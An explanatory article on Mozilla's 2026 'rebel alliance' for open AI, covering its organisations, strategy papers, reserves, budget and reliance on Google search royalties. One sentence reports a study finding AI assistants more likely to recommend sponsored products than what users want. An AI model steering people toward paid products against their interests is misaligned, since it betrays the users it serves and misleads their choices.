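# Mozilla's "rebel alliance" to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic

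## Mozilla and the January 2026 announcement

Mozilla is the nonprofit organisation behind the Firefox web browser. In January 2026 its president, Mark Surman, told the American broadcaster CNBC that Mozilla was forming "a rebel alliance of sorts", a loose network of start-ups, software developers, nonprofits and technologists who want to make artificial intelligence more open and check the power a few large companies have over it. The coverage named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies Mozilla was challenging. Mozilla reported about $1.4 billion in reserves, a large sum for a nonprofit but very little compared with what OpenAI and Anthropic had raised.

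### What Mozilla is

Mozilla is the name of several organisations. It began in 1998 as a project to build a browser from open source code, which anyone may read, change and pass on. The Mozilla Foundation followed in 2003. According to its portfolio strategy (Mozilla, 2025), Mozilla promised the public and the American tax authorities at the time that it would "guard the open nature of the internet". Firefox 1.0 came out in 2004.

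By January 2026 the Foundation headed a small group of organisations. Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox, MZLA Technologies makes the email program Thunderbird, Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups, and Mozilla.ai builds tools for developers who work with AI. A newer organisation, Mozilla Data Collective, runs a platform for sharing data sets. The Foundation owned and controlled the companies. *Doing for AI what we did for the web*, the opening of Mozilla's annual report for 2025/26, gives this ownership as the reason to trust that they will put the public interest first and return all profits to the mission.

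Firefox is still Mozilla's largest product by far. *Investing in a rebel alliance*, the chapter on money in Mozilla's annual report, gives it about 200 million monthly users and Thunderbird about 20 million. The strategy paper, written some months earlier, gives 145 million for Firefox. The two figures probably count different things (the lower one may leave out phones), and because both are in circulation, year-to-year comparisons of Mozilla's reach could mix them up.

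Mozilla has reorganized since the announcement. In June 2026 a new nonprofit under the Foundation, Mozilla.org, became fully operational. It now owns the companies and the trademarks, sets long-term strategy, decides where money goes and pays the Foundation an annual operating grant. Mozilla compares Mozilla.org's role to that of an endowment. The Foundation still has ultimate control because it appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, but its own work has narrowed to philanthropy. Surman, who ran the Foundation as executive director for 15 years, is president of Mozilla.org.

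### The turn to AI

In 2019, Mozilla moved most of the Foundation's grant-making and campaigning to what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning roughly AI that leaves people in control and holds its builders accountable. Surman (2024) wrote in *Evolving Together* that some of the early efforts "didn't go anywhere". A few lasted, including Common Voice, in which volunteers record speech so that developers can build AI for languages the market neglects. Building on those, Mozilla added two organisations that would work on AI from the start: Mozilla Ventures, launched in late 2022, and Mozilla.ai, in early 2023.

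By 2024 the venture fund had backed 45 companies, but Mozilla itself did not "yet have a real product" in AI, a big enough foothold, or a clear path to an economic model for the new era, Surman wrote. In November 2024 the Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and dropped its advocacy division, Zack Whittaker of TechCrunch reported. Advocacy had been half of the work that Mozilla turned towards AI in 2019. The annual report of January 2026 still lists it among the ways Mozilla supports communities, but after the layoffs Mozilla focused mainly on companies and investments.

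The strategy paper of June 2025 turned this into a plan for 2026 to 2028, the first to cover every Mozilla organisation. Mozilla wants to supply developers with open source AI tools, give consumers AI products they can trust, and build public-interest technology with governments and communities. This last area includes sovereign AI, which a country or institution can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. Mozilla judges all this work against a "double bottom line" of mission and money, and the paper set targets for both. By 2028 every operating organisation should have at least one flagship AI offering that advances Mozilla's principles, up from 40% at the start. Revenue from sources other than search should grow by 20% a year from about $90 million. At least three organisations should each earn more than $25 million a year from outside sources, up from one.

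In the paper's page of weaknesses, Mozilla conceded that it had few people experienced in AI and that search still brought in about 85% of revenue (80%, in another passage). The entry on execution reads "Mixed track record turning ideas into action into results. Slow." The paper also divides Mozilla's reinvention into phases, and in the phase that begins in 2026, Mozilla is to "ship truly new things".

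Mozilla released the paper in November 2025, with a blog post that opened a series on the strategy. In another post, on 8 January 2026, Mozilla argued that developers should own the AI they build on instead of renting it. The annual report, *State of Mozilla*, and the CNBC interview followed on 27 January. The report includes the double bottom line in a softer form, without numerical targets. Revenue sources are to "diversify" at no stated rate, and the mission goal for Mozilla's own products is now that they offer useful, trustworthy AI "or 'no AI at all'".

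### What Surman said, and who belongs

In an interview with CNBC's Ashley Capoot, Surman said that people were "banding together to create something good in the world" and described the opponent as "this thing that threatens us". According to PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths*, the aim was to make AI more trustworthy and to counterbalance the largest players.

Accounts of the interview tended to be more specific than Mozilla had been. eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* says Mozilla plans to put its reserves of about $1.4 billion behind AI projects with a social mission. In its annual report, Mozilla wrote only that it was "focusing" its reserves, brand and people on shifting the balance of power in AI, without naming a sum for the alliance. Most of the spending it planned for 2026 was for Firefox, Thunderbird and its other core products.

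The alliance has no membership, charter or joint budget. Mozilla describes it by listing kinds of people, and the list varies slightly between pages. Open source developers, responsible start-ups and public-interest technologists are nearly always included; fellows and philanthropists appear in one place, activists and researchers in another. The broadest version includes "anyone building AI that gives users agency, choice, and trust". By that definition, a company could belong without having heard of the alliance. Mozilla describes itself as both one player among many and an investor "making bets on its peers".

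The closest thing to a list of the alliance's members is a page in Mozilla's annual report, *Building collective power*, which invites readers to find 13 "rebels" in a drawing of a city. Six work for Mozilla organisations, two are Mozilla volunteers, and five founded start-ups backed by Mozilla Ventures. An illustrated feature may leave out other members, and the report invites developers, investors, teachers and policymakers to join. But the page is weak evidence that independent groups had gathered around a common cause, because all 13 people already had ties to Mozilla.

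Mozilla would answer that the looseness is deliberate. Its founding mission statement from the 1990s, which the strategy paper quotes with approval, said the project would "function as a switchboard" for thousands of people working separately. Surman argued in 2024 that big companies reinvent themselves by consolidating, whereas Mozilla's approach is to "fan out, find allies, and look for cracks in the system". The argument has some merit, because open source software has often grown this way. But the looseness also means that nobody outside Mozilla can tell whether the alliance is growing, and Mozilla once made such growth easier to judge.

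### An old phrase

On 27 January 2020, six years to the day before the CNBC interview, Mozilla (2020) published a post about its "rebel alliance". The phrase then referred to the volunteers and outside organisations who help make Mozilla's products. Mozilla reported that well over 14,000 people had contributed in 2018, and that people who were not employees made 52% of the contributions it could trace. Outsiders also filed 58% of the reports of Firefox regressions, which are faults in features that used to work.

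In 2024 Surman used "rebel alliance" to describe the open source projects, Linux among them, that had loosened Microsoft's grip on the web. The November 2025 post applied the phrase to AI, where "a rebel alliance of sorts is gathering". The January announcement repeated this two-month-old language and a seven-month-old strategy, and chiefly brought them an audience. In June, Surman (2026) extended the label in *Mozilla President*, a commentary for *Fortune*, to open source AI efforts by middle powers such as Canada and the European Union.

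All these uses after 2020 draw on Mozilla's contest with Microsoft, which Mozilla describes in two ways. In the November post, Mozilla recalled that Internet Explorer once had 95% of the browser market and that Firefox brought it down to 55% within a few years. In the annual report, Mozilla plays down its own place in the browser market and credits the victory to the wider ecosystem it helped to build, where openness could thrive. If Firefox was responsible, the AI alliance needs a product that very many people prefer to the ones they have, but if the ecosystem was responsible, many smaller successes might be enough.

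Mozilla's own market analysis points to a weakness in the comparison under either reading. Another copy of a browser costs its maker almost nothing, but each additional AI user adds a real cost, which favours whoever has the most money. Surman has also granted that the victory over Microsoft changed who controlled the web "at least for a time".

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic

In its annual report Mozilla wrote mostly of "big tech" and "a handful of big companies". The press understandably focused on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell access to some of the most capable models in the world, and both had raised more money than any nonprofit can. Mozilla Ventures had started with $35 million. By January 2026 OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to PitchBook figures in Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman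 seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026).

Both companies also began with public-benefit aims that sound much like Mozilla's. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory meant to develop AI for the good of humanity, without needing to earn a return. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise capital, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control and a stake of about a quarter. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose and made it a public benefit corporation from the start.

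Mozilla describes the makers of Firefox and Thunderbird as public benefit companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic are too, so legal form does not separate the two sides. They differ more clearly in ownership. Every Mozilla organisation is either a nonprofit or owned by one, while outside investors hold large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and expect a return. Mozilla gives the assurance that a nonprofit at the top keeps the companies below it faithful. OpenAI's history is a reason for some caution about this, because OpenAI also had a nonprofit at the top and its need for capital still changed the company.

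### Closed, open-weight and open source

The dispute is largely about who can obtain an AI model. A model stores what it has learned from its training data in a very large set of numbers called weights. The owner of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through the owner's service. Developers usually connect to it through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and pay according to use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model, though usually without seeing the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Open source AI in the strict sense also includes what other people need to study, change and share the whole system. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes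 the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights.

Mozilla often uses "open source AI" to include open-weight models. The boundary between the two is disputed, and in August 2026 Surman was still asking in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* what "meaningful openness" requires.

Mozilla's complaint extends beyond models to the AI stack, the layers that an AI product needs: computing hardware, models, data, and the developer software on top. Part of that software is the harness around a model, which determines what the model can see, remember and do. Mozilla's strategy concentrates on the tools, standards and platforms in this upper layer, which developers use to build AI products. It relies on others for the models, and many of the strongest open-weight ones come from large technology companies and from China. Mozilla listed this dependence among the threats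 to its plan in June 2025, writing that if those developers stop releasing their models and there is no public alternative at the frontier, "Mozilla's strategy is obsolete / outflanked."

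## The "Owners, not renters" strategy

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, explained the reasoning behind the plan in *Owners, not renters*, a post of 8 January 2026. Krikorian, who previously worked at Twitter, Uber and the Democratic National Committee, fears that people will soon rent their intelligence. Their ability to reason and make decisions would then depend on systems they cannot inspect, and the providers could change the terms at any time. He wants people, companies and countries to own the AI they rely on. Most of the post is about how that could happen when developers mostly choose to rent.

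### Why closed systems win, for now

The argument starts from the browser, which engineers call a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it, for example by blocking ads. Krikorian expects AI to take over this position between people and the internet. He calls it "Layer 8", above the seven layers into which engineers traditionally divide a network. AI agents will filter what people read, influence what they buy and negotiate for them, so it matters whose interests the agents serve. In June, Krikorian told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that a new paper from Princeton and the University of Washington had found AI assistants more likely to recommend a sponsored product than the one the user might actually want.

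Krikorian concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use. A developer can have a working prototype within minutes by calling one API, and the provider supplies the hardware, hosting, safety filters, monitoring and billing. A developer who prefers open systems has to find a model in one place and tools in another, then fit together parts from dozens of projects that make different assumptions. Krikorian admits he has used closed systems himself for late-night side projects. He sees this as a "developer experience problem" that better engineering can solve, rather than a sign that developers have abandoned their principles.

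Openness will therefore win only if it is "the better deal", meaning cheaper, more capable and just as easy to use. Krikorian sees several changes making this more likely. Small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, now do specific tasks well on hardware that organisations already own. Some companies save money by running open models themselves (Pinterest has reported saving millions of dollars). Governments are increasingly unwilling to depend on foreign suppliers, and consumers want AI that works across all their tools. Krikorian thinks open models are catching up fast in capability and that usability is the remaining gap.

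This argument is practical, but if developers choose on price and convenience, they will go back to renting whenever a closed supplier makes a better offer. The change will last only if they also value ownership for its own sake.

An event in June 2026 suggested that it is. The US government suspended access to Mythos, a highly capable Anthropic model, and Surman wrote in *Fortune* (2026) that this unnerved governments and companies around the world. Krikorian wrote that American companies learned they had been "renting permission all along". The cutoff came from a government rather than a vendor seeking more profit, but customers were just as exposed, and a model on their own machines would have kept running. Open software that only connects to a rented model would not have protected them unless they had a replacement model ready. In July, Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the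 Dangerous Path?*, accordingly advised developers who use a closed model to keep an open one ready for production.

### Four layers and five commitments

Krikorian names developer experience, data, models and compute as four areas where the industry's practices are not yet fixed. These correspond to the four layers of the open AI stack Mozilla wants. The largest AI companies are building closed versions of all four, and each layer strengthens the others. Data improves the models, the models improve the applications, and the applications produce more data that only the platform can use. Mozilla would like many stacks with interchangeable parts, and says it does not want to own or control the movement that builds them.

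| Layer | What Mozilla wants | What Mozilla has behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interfaces | Tools for building AI products that do not tie the developer to one supplier | Mozilla.ai's any-suite, a set of open source tools |
| Data | Clear origins, consent, and a share of the value for the people who supply data | Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for licensed data |
| Models | Smaller, specialised models that users can inspect, adapt and swap | Other developers' models, plus investments and grants |
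| Compute | Hardware spread over many owners, including public clouds and idle machines | A stated intention to explore distributed training with Flower, a start-up it has backed |

The post ends with five commitments for 2026. Mozilla.ai is to make getting started with open AI as simple as a single API call. The Data Collective is to build its marketplace, while Mozilla Ventures and the Foundation are to fund other people's work. These organisations already existed when Krikorian wrote the post, so the commitments mostly extended existing work. Mozilla.ai has released the most software of the group. Its home page, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, offers two products and several free tools for developers.

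The other two commitments were looser. Mozilla promised to learn from governments and enterprises that adopt AI they can audit and control, but named none in the post. The partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, is the clearest example of such work. Mozilla also promised to "show up for the community" with a newsletter, meetups, hackathons, a survey of developers and a new track at its festival, MozFest. In July 2026, Mozilla published the survey answers of more than 950 developers in its first report on open source AI. Krikorian also writes a newsletter called *Owners, Not Renters*.

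None of the five commitments addresses compute, which Krikorian calls "the choke point" because access to specialised chips still determines who can train AI and run it at scale. The 2026 roadmap in Mozilla's annual report has no item for it either. In its June 2025 strategy paper, Mozilla planned to "aggressively explore" federated training with Flower, look for start-ups that use computing power more efficiently, and consider paying academics to work on the problem. In federated training, many separate machines each train on the data they hold and send back only their changes to the model, so nobody has to gather everything in one data centre. This is speculative research, whereas the other layers have products. If it worked well for large models, it would take away much of the big companies' advantage.

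Mozilla is not alone in this. Current AI, a nonprofit founded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has tried to map all of open source AI. According to Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, the first version described 421 products in detail, including 266 software tools and libraries but only 20 hardware projects. People who build open AI tend to work in areas where a small team can make progress, which seldom include hardware.

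### Three pillars and a self-assessment

Krikorian wrote mainly for developers, the focus of only one of the three pillars in Mozilla's strategy for 2026 to 2028. That pillar, developer platforms, rests on the belief that independent technology companies cannot thrive without a strong open source AI ecosystem. Mozilla sees its opening in the "middle layer", the software that connects models to data and applications. The paper compares this with the Linux distributions of the 1990s, which bundled Linux and the other programs people needed into one installation. Nobody had yet done the same for AI, and Mozilla hoped that Mozilla.ai would.

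The second pillar is consumer products. Mozilla expects new AI interfaces to replace the traditional browser and email program, and it wants to help shape them. It is betting that many people will choose products they trust. The move is also defensive, because most of Mozilla's income comes from search and people are turning from search engines to AI. Under the third pillar, public-interest AI, Mozilla wants governments, philanthropists and communities to pool their resources and build what the market neglects. The pillars are meant to support one another. Open source tools would supply the parts for consumer and public-interest products, much as web technology and Firefox once supported each other.

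In the same paper, Mozilla listed scarce AI talent, dependence on search and slow execution among its weaknesses, and it admitted shortcomings under every pillar. It had "yet to become a player in its own right in open source AI". Many people saw Firefox and Thunderbird as outdated, and Mozilla's experiments with AI interfaces were "early and limited", with no overall theory of what they should lead to. Outsiders saw the Foundation as an advocacy group, not a builder of technology. Among the threats, Mozilla noted that others were already reinventing the browser while it was "still getting started", and that generations of users care less about privacy than it does.

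Few organisations publish such a list, and Mozilla deserves credit for it. But the weaknesses are particularly damaging to this strategy. If Krikorian is right that open AI suffers from poor usability, the remedy is to ship polished software quickly and keep improving it, which takes AI engineers and good execution. The ambition was not new either. *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* (Surman and Draief, 2023) had already announced in March 2023 a community that would build trustworthy open source AI tools independently of the technology giants. More than two years later, Mozilla still did not consider itself a player.

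Mozilla's best answer is that its reserves let it be patient. The paper lists them as a strength that leaves Mozilla "unusually free to bet long-term". Mozilla had also brought in new senior leaders in 2024 and 2025, and the plan does not require it to write most of the code itself.

### What happened to Internet Explorer

Krikorian's main evidence that an open challenger can win is Mozilla's own past. The post repeats the claim that Firefox cut Internet Explorer's share from 95% to 55% "in just a few years". Traffic counts from the period broadly agree, although the fall took five or six years. Internet Explorer peaked at about 95% around 2003 and 2004, slightly later than the post implies. By early 2010, a little over five years after Firefox 1.0, the analytics firm StatCounter put Internet Explorer at about 55% and Firefox at just under a third. Google's Chrome, then little more than a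 year old, had about 6%, so most of the share Microsoft had lost by then had gone to Firefox.

Firefox was a good product, with tabs, pop-up blocking and many add-ons, but it was also lucky that Microsoft neglected Internet Explorer. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and no major new version until 2006, and security holes in version 6 gave people a strong reason to leave. Google, which had its own reasons to want a browser that Microsoft did not control, paid Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine. Unlike Microsoft in those years, OpenAI and Anthropic keep updating their products. They release new models several times a year and also build developer tools.

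Mozilla could reply that closed companies will always neglect to make it easy for customers to leave. Krikorian argues that a closed product makes money "by making itself expensive to leave", whereas an open one survives only as long as people find it worth using. This gives Mozilla a real opening, but the freedom to leave is harder to sell than pop-up blocking because people tend to notice that they are locked in only when they try to go.

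Firefox's victory did not last. Its share peaked at about 32% around the end of 2009. Chrome overtook Firefox in 2011, then Internet Explorer in 2012. In recent counts, Chrome accounts for roughly two thirds of web use worldwide and Firefox for 2% to 3%. Chrome was fast, and Google advertised it on one of the most visited pages on the web. People also moved to phones, which come with Google's or Apple's browser preinstalled. Krikorian's post mentions that mobile platforms became walled gardens but leaves out Firefox's decline.

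The omission matters because Krikorian draws a large lesson from the story. In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Krikorian writes that a single company wanted to control how people reached the web, but that "an open community made sure it never could". Chrome's position makes that claim too optimistic. The browser market became concentrated even though Chrome is also built on an open source project, Chromium, whose code anyone may copy. Google leads Chromium, and most rival browsers now depend on it.

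A fairer version of Mozilla's case would rest on standards. Nobody needs Google's permission to publish a website, and a page written to common standards will open in any modern browser. Firefox helped make this possible when many sites worked properly only in Internet Explorer, and that openness has outlasted Firefox's popularity. In AI, Mozilla could again lose most of its users and still leave something valuable behind if the standards it supports are widely adopted.

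### Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP

The other precedent is LAMP, a combination of four free programs that developers began using in the late 1990s to serve web pages: the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and PHP, a language for generating pages. Krikorian says LAMP succeeded because it became easier to use than the commercial alternatives and let developers build things that no commercial platform would have prioritized. By March 2026 Krikorian was promising a "LAMP stack for AI", according to the abstract of a conference talk, SoCal Linux Expo's *Owners, not Renters* (2026).

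Tim O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* offers a somewhat different explanation, crediting modularity. O'Reilly, a technology publisher who followed these events closely, recalls that Netscape and Microsoft tried to build every feature into their web servers. Apache's developers kept theirs simple and made it easy for outsiders to extend, and within a few years Apache was far ahead. Parts of LAMP could likewise fall out of fashion without bringing down the rest. OpenOffice, by contrast, was nominally open source but came as one large block, and it never attracted much of a community.

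The two accounts imply different directions for Mozilla. A developer who wants everything to work after a single call wants an integrated product, but in O'Reilly's history the integrated products lost. Mozilla responds that any-suite is modular, so developers should be able to use one part without the others. The practical test of the strategy is whether loosely connected tools can be as convenient as a closed service.

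Protocols, the agreed rules by which programs work together, give O'Reilly some hope. The Model Context Protocol lets any AI application connect to outside tools and data without custom work for each pairing. Anthropic, one of the companies Mozilla set out to challenge, created this important part of the open stack, which now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

LAMP's history also raises the question of who benefits when open software succeeds. O'Reilly credits open source with allowing companies like Google and Amazon to grow free of Microsoft, and these are now among the giants whose power worries Mozilla. Shreeharsh Kelkar, in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open source was meant to free computer users but freed developers instead. Krikorian's post is open to the same objection, since he expects developers to build the open ecosystem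 themselves once they have good tools. Mozilla can point to its other two pillars, which are meant for consumers and the public, but it conceded in its own paper that its work on new consumer products had barely begun.

### Where AI is different

LAMP's developers mostly contributed their time. Yoav Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open source software thrives on contributed labour and that the debate about open models sometimes ignores money. A programmer can write part of a web server in the evenings and give it away, but a large training run needs someone to pay for the chips and electricity.

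Mozilla argues that open AI does not need to win at the most expensive end of AI development. Krikorian told Hendrix that OpenAI and Anthropic should keep working at the "extreme frontier", where progress takes a lot of capital, while everyday use moves to open systems that run locally. On a personal website, Krikorian says that renting AI is not worthwhile for ninety percent of work. Mozilla has in a sense rented a frontier model itself, since its Firefox team was among the few to get early access to Mythos and used it to find security holes in the browser. Public funding can also substitute for volunteers. A Swiss consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

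This division of labour is sensible, but it is also a retreat. In June 2025 the first pillar was an open source ecosystem that "matches the capabilities of Big AI" and eventually wins. A year later Krikorian was content to leave the most capable systems to the big laboratories. The ninety percent is a rough figure, and the share worth renting could grow if the most capable models keep making new kinds of work possible.

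The cost of running AI is a separate difficulty. According to MIT Sloan's report on research by Nagle and Yue, a few closed suppliers can charge high markups, while anyone can run an open model for the price of the computing power. Users of open models therefore avoid the markup but still have to pay for computing. Krikorian told Hendrix that running a personal AI agent cost about $1,500 a month. Moving the work to a laptop's own chip might reduce that to $50, which Krikorian thought was still too much for most people.

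The distinction between owners and renters is also blurry, because a company that downloads a model and runs it in somebody else's data centre owns the weights but rents nearly everything else. *Why Google Pays Rent* describes a contract under which even Google will rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Mozilla's entire reserves would cover about a month and a half of those payments.

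Mozilla can answer that most users don't need that scale. Its report shows capable open models running on a single server and weaker ones on a single chip, both with some loss of quality. A customer who rents hardware for an open model can also take that model to another supplier, unlike a customer of a closed service. This is weaker ownership than the slogan suggests, but it gives the customer some bargaining power.

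The final difference is that many large companies already support open models. Microsoft did not give away the code of Internet Explorer, but in July 2026 it and 34 other companies, including Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter warning Washington against restricting open models too tightly. Krikorian reports that Mozilla signed as well. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* attributes the companies' enthusiasm to an old business strategy of making whatever customers need alongside your own product as cheap as possible. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if models are free. Stratechery's *Open Source* notes that Amazon unveiled its own open-weight model at its cloud computing conference.

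Such allies give away models that Mozilla could never afford to train, but only for as long as it suits them. Giving models away can also create new dominant suppliers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible "new consolidation of market power" around two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and finds that developers are disclosing less about their training data. If most people built on two companies' free models, that would be better than renting from two companies, but still some way from the decentralised industry that Mozilla describes.

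Mozilla has two good replies. First, nobody can recall weights once they are public, so today's open models will remain available even if their makers change course, although they will become outdated. Second, Mozilla can spread its dependence across more suppliers. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

Krikorian argues that as models get cheaper and easier to exchange, they become less important and power moves to the harness around them, which a smaller company can build with far less capital. He told Hendrix that a good harness makes the same model 10 to 20% better at coding tasks. If he is right, it matters less who trains the models, and Mozilla has chosen the layer where a nonprofit can still compete. He also warns that the big laboratories have noticed this shift and are closing off their own harnesses.

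Drew Breunig, a developer whom O'Reilly quotes, says that each new version of the leading models moves a little more of a product's behaviour into the weights and out of the harness, the surrounding software that developers can edit. Addy Osmani, who runs a conference with O'Reilly, says that almost none of the people he works with touch the weights, but they rewrite the harness "pretty constantly". Both observations can be true, because developers work on the parts they can change. But if Breunig is right, the harness will determine less of a product's behaviour with each new generation of models, and Mozilla will depend more on the companies that train them.

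## The $1.4 billion in reserves

Mozilla could reduce that dependence if it had enough money to train large models itself or to pay others to do so. It has about $1.4 billion in general savings, but it has not set up a fund of that size for start-ups or AI, and it still earns most of its income from a browser. Many accounts of the January 2026 announcement suggested that it had plenty to spend. Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance' To Take on Industry Heavyweights* described Mozilla as "deploying roughly $1.4 billion in reserves" to fund an alliance of start-ups, and *Mozilla Mobilizes $1.4 Billion Rebel Alliance to Challenge AI Giants* used the word "bankroll".

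### What the figure measures

The $1.4 billion figure matches Mozilla's net assets, which are what the Foundation and its companies own minus what they owe. Net assets were $1,405.5 million at the end of 2024, according to the audited accounts for that year, the latest that Mozilla links from its annual report.

Mozilla held $241.8 million in cash and $1,089.4 million in investments. It could spend most of this $1,331.2 million fairly soon, because nearly all the investments are easy to sell. Only $23.9 million, less than 2% of net assets, was in non-marketable investments, the class that includes stakes in start-ups. Some of these stakes may be worth more than their value in the accounts.

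The remaining $74 million is Mozilla's other assets minus its liabilities. These assets include deferred taxes, which are savings Mozilla expects on future tax bills, and goodwill, the part of the price of an acquired company that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Mozilla cannot spend either, so its usable reserves are closer to $1.3 billion, which is also the figure it used in its June 2025 strategy paper.

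The same paper explains that each core organisation submits an annual plan, and the central team, now Mozilla.org, allocates capital based on the state of the reserves. Firefox, Thunderbird and the newer AI organisations all have a claim on this money. Mozilla expects each of its venture funds, which invest in start-ups, to replenish the reserves over 10 to 12 years.

Mozilla is partly to blame for the confusion. It published the figure in a chapter called *Investing in a rebel alliance*, just before explaining who belongs to the alliance, so a hurried reader could easily think all the money was for the members.

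### How Mozilla built up its savings

Mozilla Foundation's *2016 Mozilla Audited Financial Statement* reports net assets of $426.1 million at the end of 2016. Net assets passed $1 billion in 2021, the last year covered by the foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. The table below adds later figures from its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Royalties are mostly payments from search engines for their place in Firefox.

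| Year | Net assets at year end | Royalties during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $323.6m | $417.4m |
| 2016 | $426.1m | $503.7m |
| 2021 | $1,054.2m | $527.6m |
| 2022 | $1,197.8m | $510.4m |
| 2023 | $1,336.0m | $494.9m |
| 2024 | $1,405.5m | $498.2m |

Mozilla's net assets more than tripled between 2016 and 2024, while royalties from its main business ended slightly below where they started. U.S. prices rose by about 30% over those eight years, so the royalties lost roughly a quarter of their buying power.

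Part of the explanation is that interest and dividends on Mozilla's savings rose from $3.0 million in 2016 to $95.4 million in 2024. In 2024 Mozilla took in $680.4 million in total and spent $588.2 million, a surplus of about $92 million. Without the interest and dividends it would have lost about $3 million, so it roughly broke even on its ordinary work and saved what its investments earned.

Mozilla's annual report lists "$620M in asset growth since 2020", but net assets grew by only about $563 million between the end of 2020, when they were $843.0 million, and the end of 2024. The larger figure probably refers to total assets, before subtracting what Mozilla owes.

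### The budget for 2026

Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million on all its operations in 2026, roughly a tenth more than in 2024. About 80% of this, or $520 million, was for core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird. The other 20%, about $130 million, was for expanding into trustworthy, open source AI. The podcast network TWiT, which had Surman as a guest, called this annual operating budget a "$650 million war chest" in its notes to *When You're Right, You're Right* (2026).

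That $130 million is the best available measure of what Mozilla planned to spend on its AI strategy in 2026, and it is less than a tenth of the $1.4 billion in reserves. It covers AI products and features for the public, investments in start-ups and developer tools, and grants, fellowships and community programmes. Some of these are Mozilla's own projects, and the annual report gives no breakdown, so the amount intended for people outside Mozilla could be most of the $130 million or a small part of it.

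Mozilla's past grants are a reason for some caution. In 2024 it gave $2.2 million in grants, less than half a percent of its spending. It also reports having invested $125 million in philanthropic programmes since 2020, or more than $20 million a year. Both figures can be right if most of the philanthropic money pays for programmes that Mozilla runs itself, such as Common Voice. Those programmes may do a lot of good, but they don't give independent allies money to spend as they see fit.

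Mozilla has a legal reason to do more of this work. In the strategy paper, it wrote that its charitable programmes are central to its tax-exempt status and "must remain commensurate in scope with growing investment returns". Mozilla earned $95.4 million in interest and dividends in one year, so it can afford far more than $2.2 million in grants.

Income at the 2024 level would cover Mozilla's entire $650 million budget with about $30 million left over, so Mozilla would not need to draw on its reserves. The reserves grew by $69.5 million in 2024, about half the increase of 2023. The 2026 accounts, which should come out in 2027, will be the first to show whether Mozilla drew on the reserves after announcing the alliance.

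Endowments commonly spend 4 to 5% of their value each year so that the capital lasts indefinitely. At that rate, Mozilla's $1,331 million in reserves would support $53 million to $67 million of spending a year, about half of the AI budget. Mozilla must cover the rest from its yearly income, most of which comes from Google, or let its reserves shrink.

### Google's share of the income

Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. When people search from the browser, Google earns money from the advertisements beside the results and passes a share to Mozilla. Mozilla earned $498.2 million from such royalties in 2024, mostly from Google.

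That was 73% of all revenue. Without investment income, the share rises to 85%, which is probably how Mozilla arrived at the 85% in its strategy paper. The annual report lists $658.5 million of "Firefox related income" in 2024. But royalties and everything else Mozilla earned that year, apart from interest and dividends, add up to only about $585 million, so the report's figure seems to include more than $70 million of investment returns.

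Relying on Google is awkward for an organisation that wants to weaken the hold of a few technology companies. Google is one of them, makes the browser that overtook Firefox, and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI. A challenger can be effective while taking a rival's money, as Firefox was in its best years, but Google's payments help to fund the $130 million and would be hard for Mozilla to replace.

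Mozilla has taken some steps towards relying on other companies. In August 2026, it built the private search engine Startpage into the desktop version of Firefox in five European countries and brought in Exa, a search company, to supply material for its AI answers. Firefox users were already making more than a billion Startpage searches a year without the built-in option, according to Rijo (2026), in *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*. But Startpage is only an option in a menu, and most people never change the default. Rijo interprets the deals as a decision to buy capabilities that Mozilla lacks. "Partnerships get us down the road faster," said Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, chief executive of Mozilla Corporation.

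### The case against Google's payments

Mozilla could lose its payments from Google because of an antitrust case against Google. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google over the deals that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. One remedy proposed after the ruling was to ban Google from paying for default placement altogether.

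Mozilla objected in May 2025 by filing an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. According to Mozilla's *The future of the web depends on getting this right*, its finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, had testified that changing to another search provider would cause a "precipitous" fall in revenue. Mozilla argued that the money also pays for Gecko, the browser engine that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen in Firefox. Gecko is the last competitor to Google's Chromium that runs across different makers' devices. Mozilla warned that if Firefox failed, Apple and Google would have even more control of the web.

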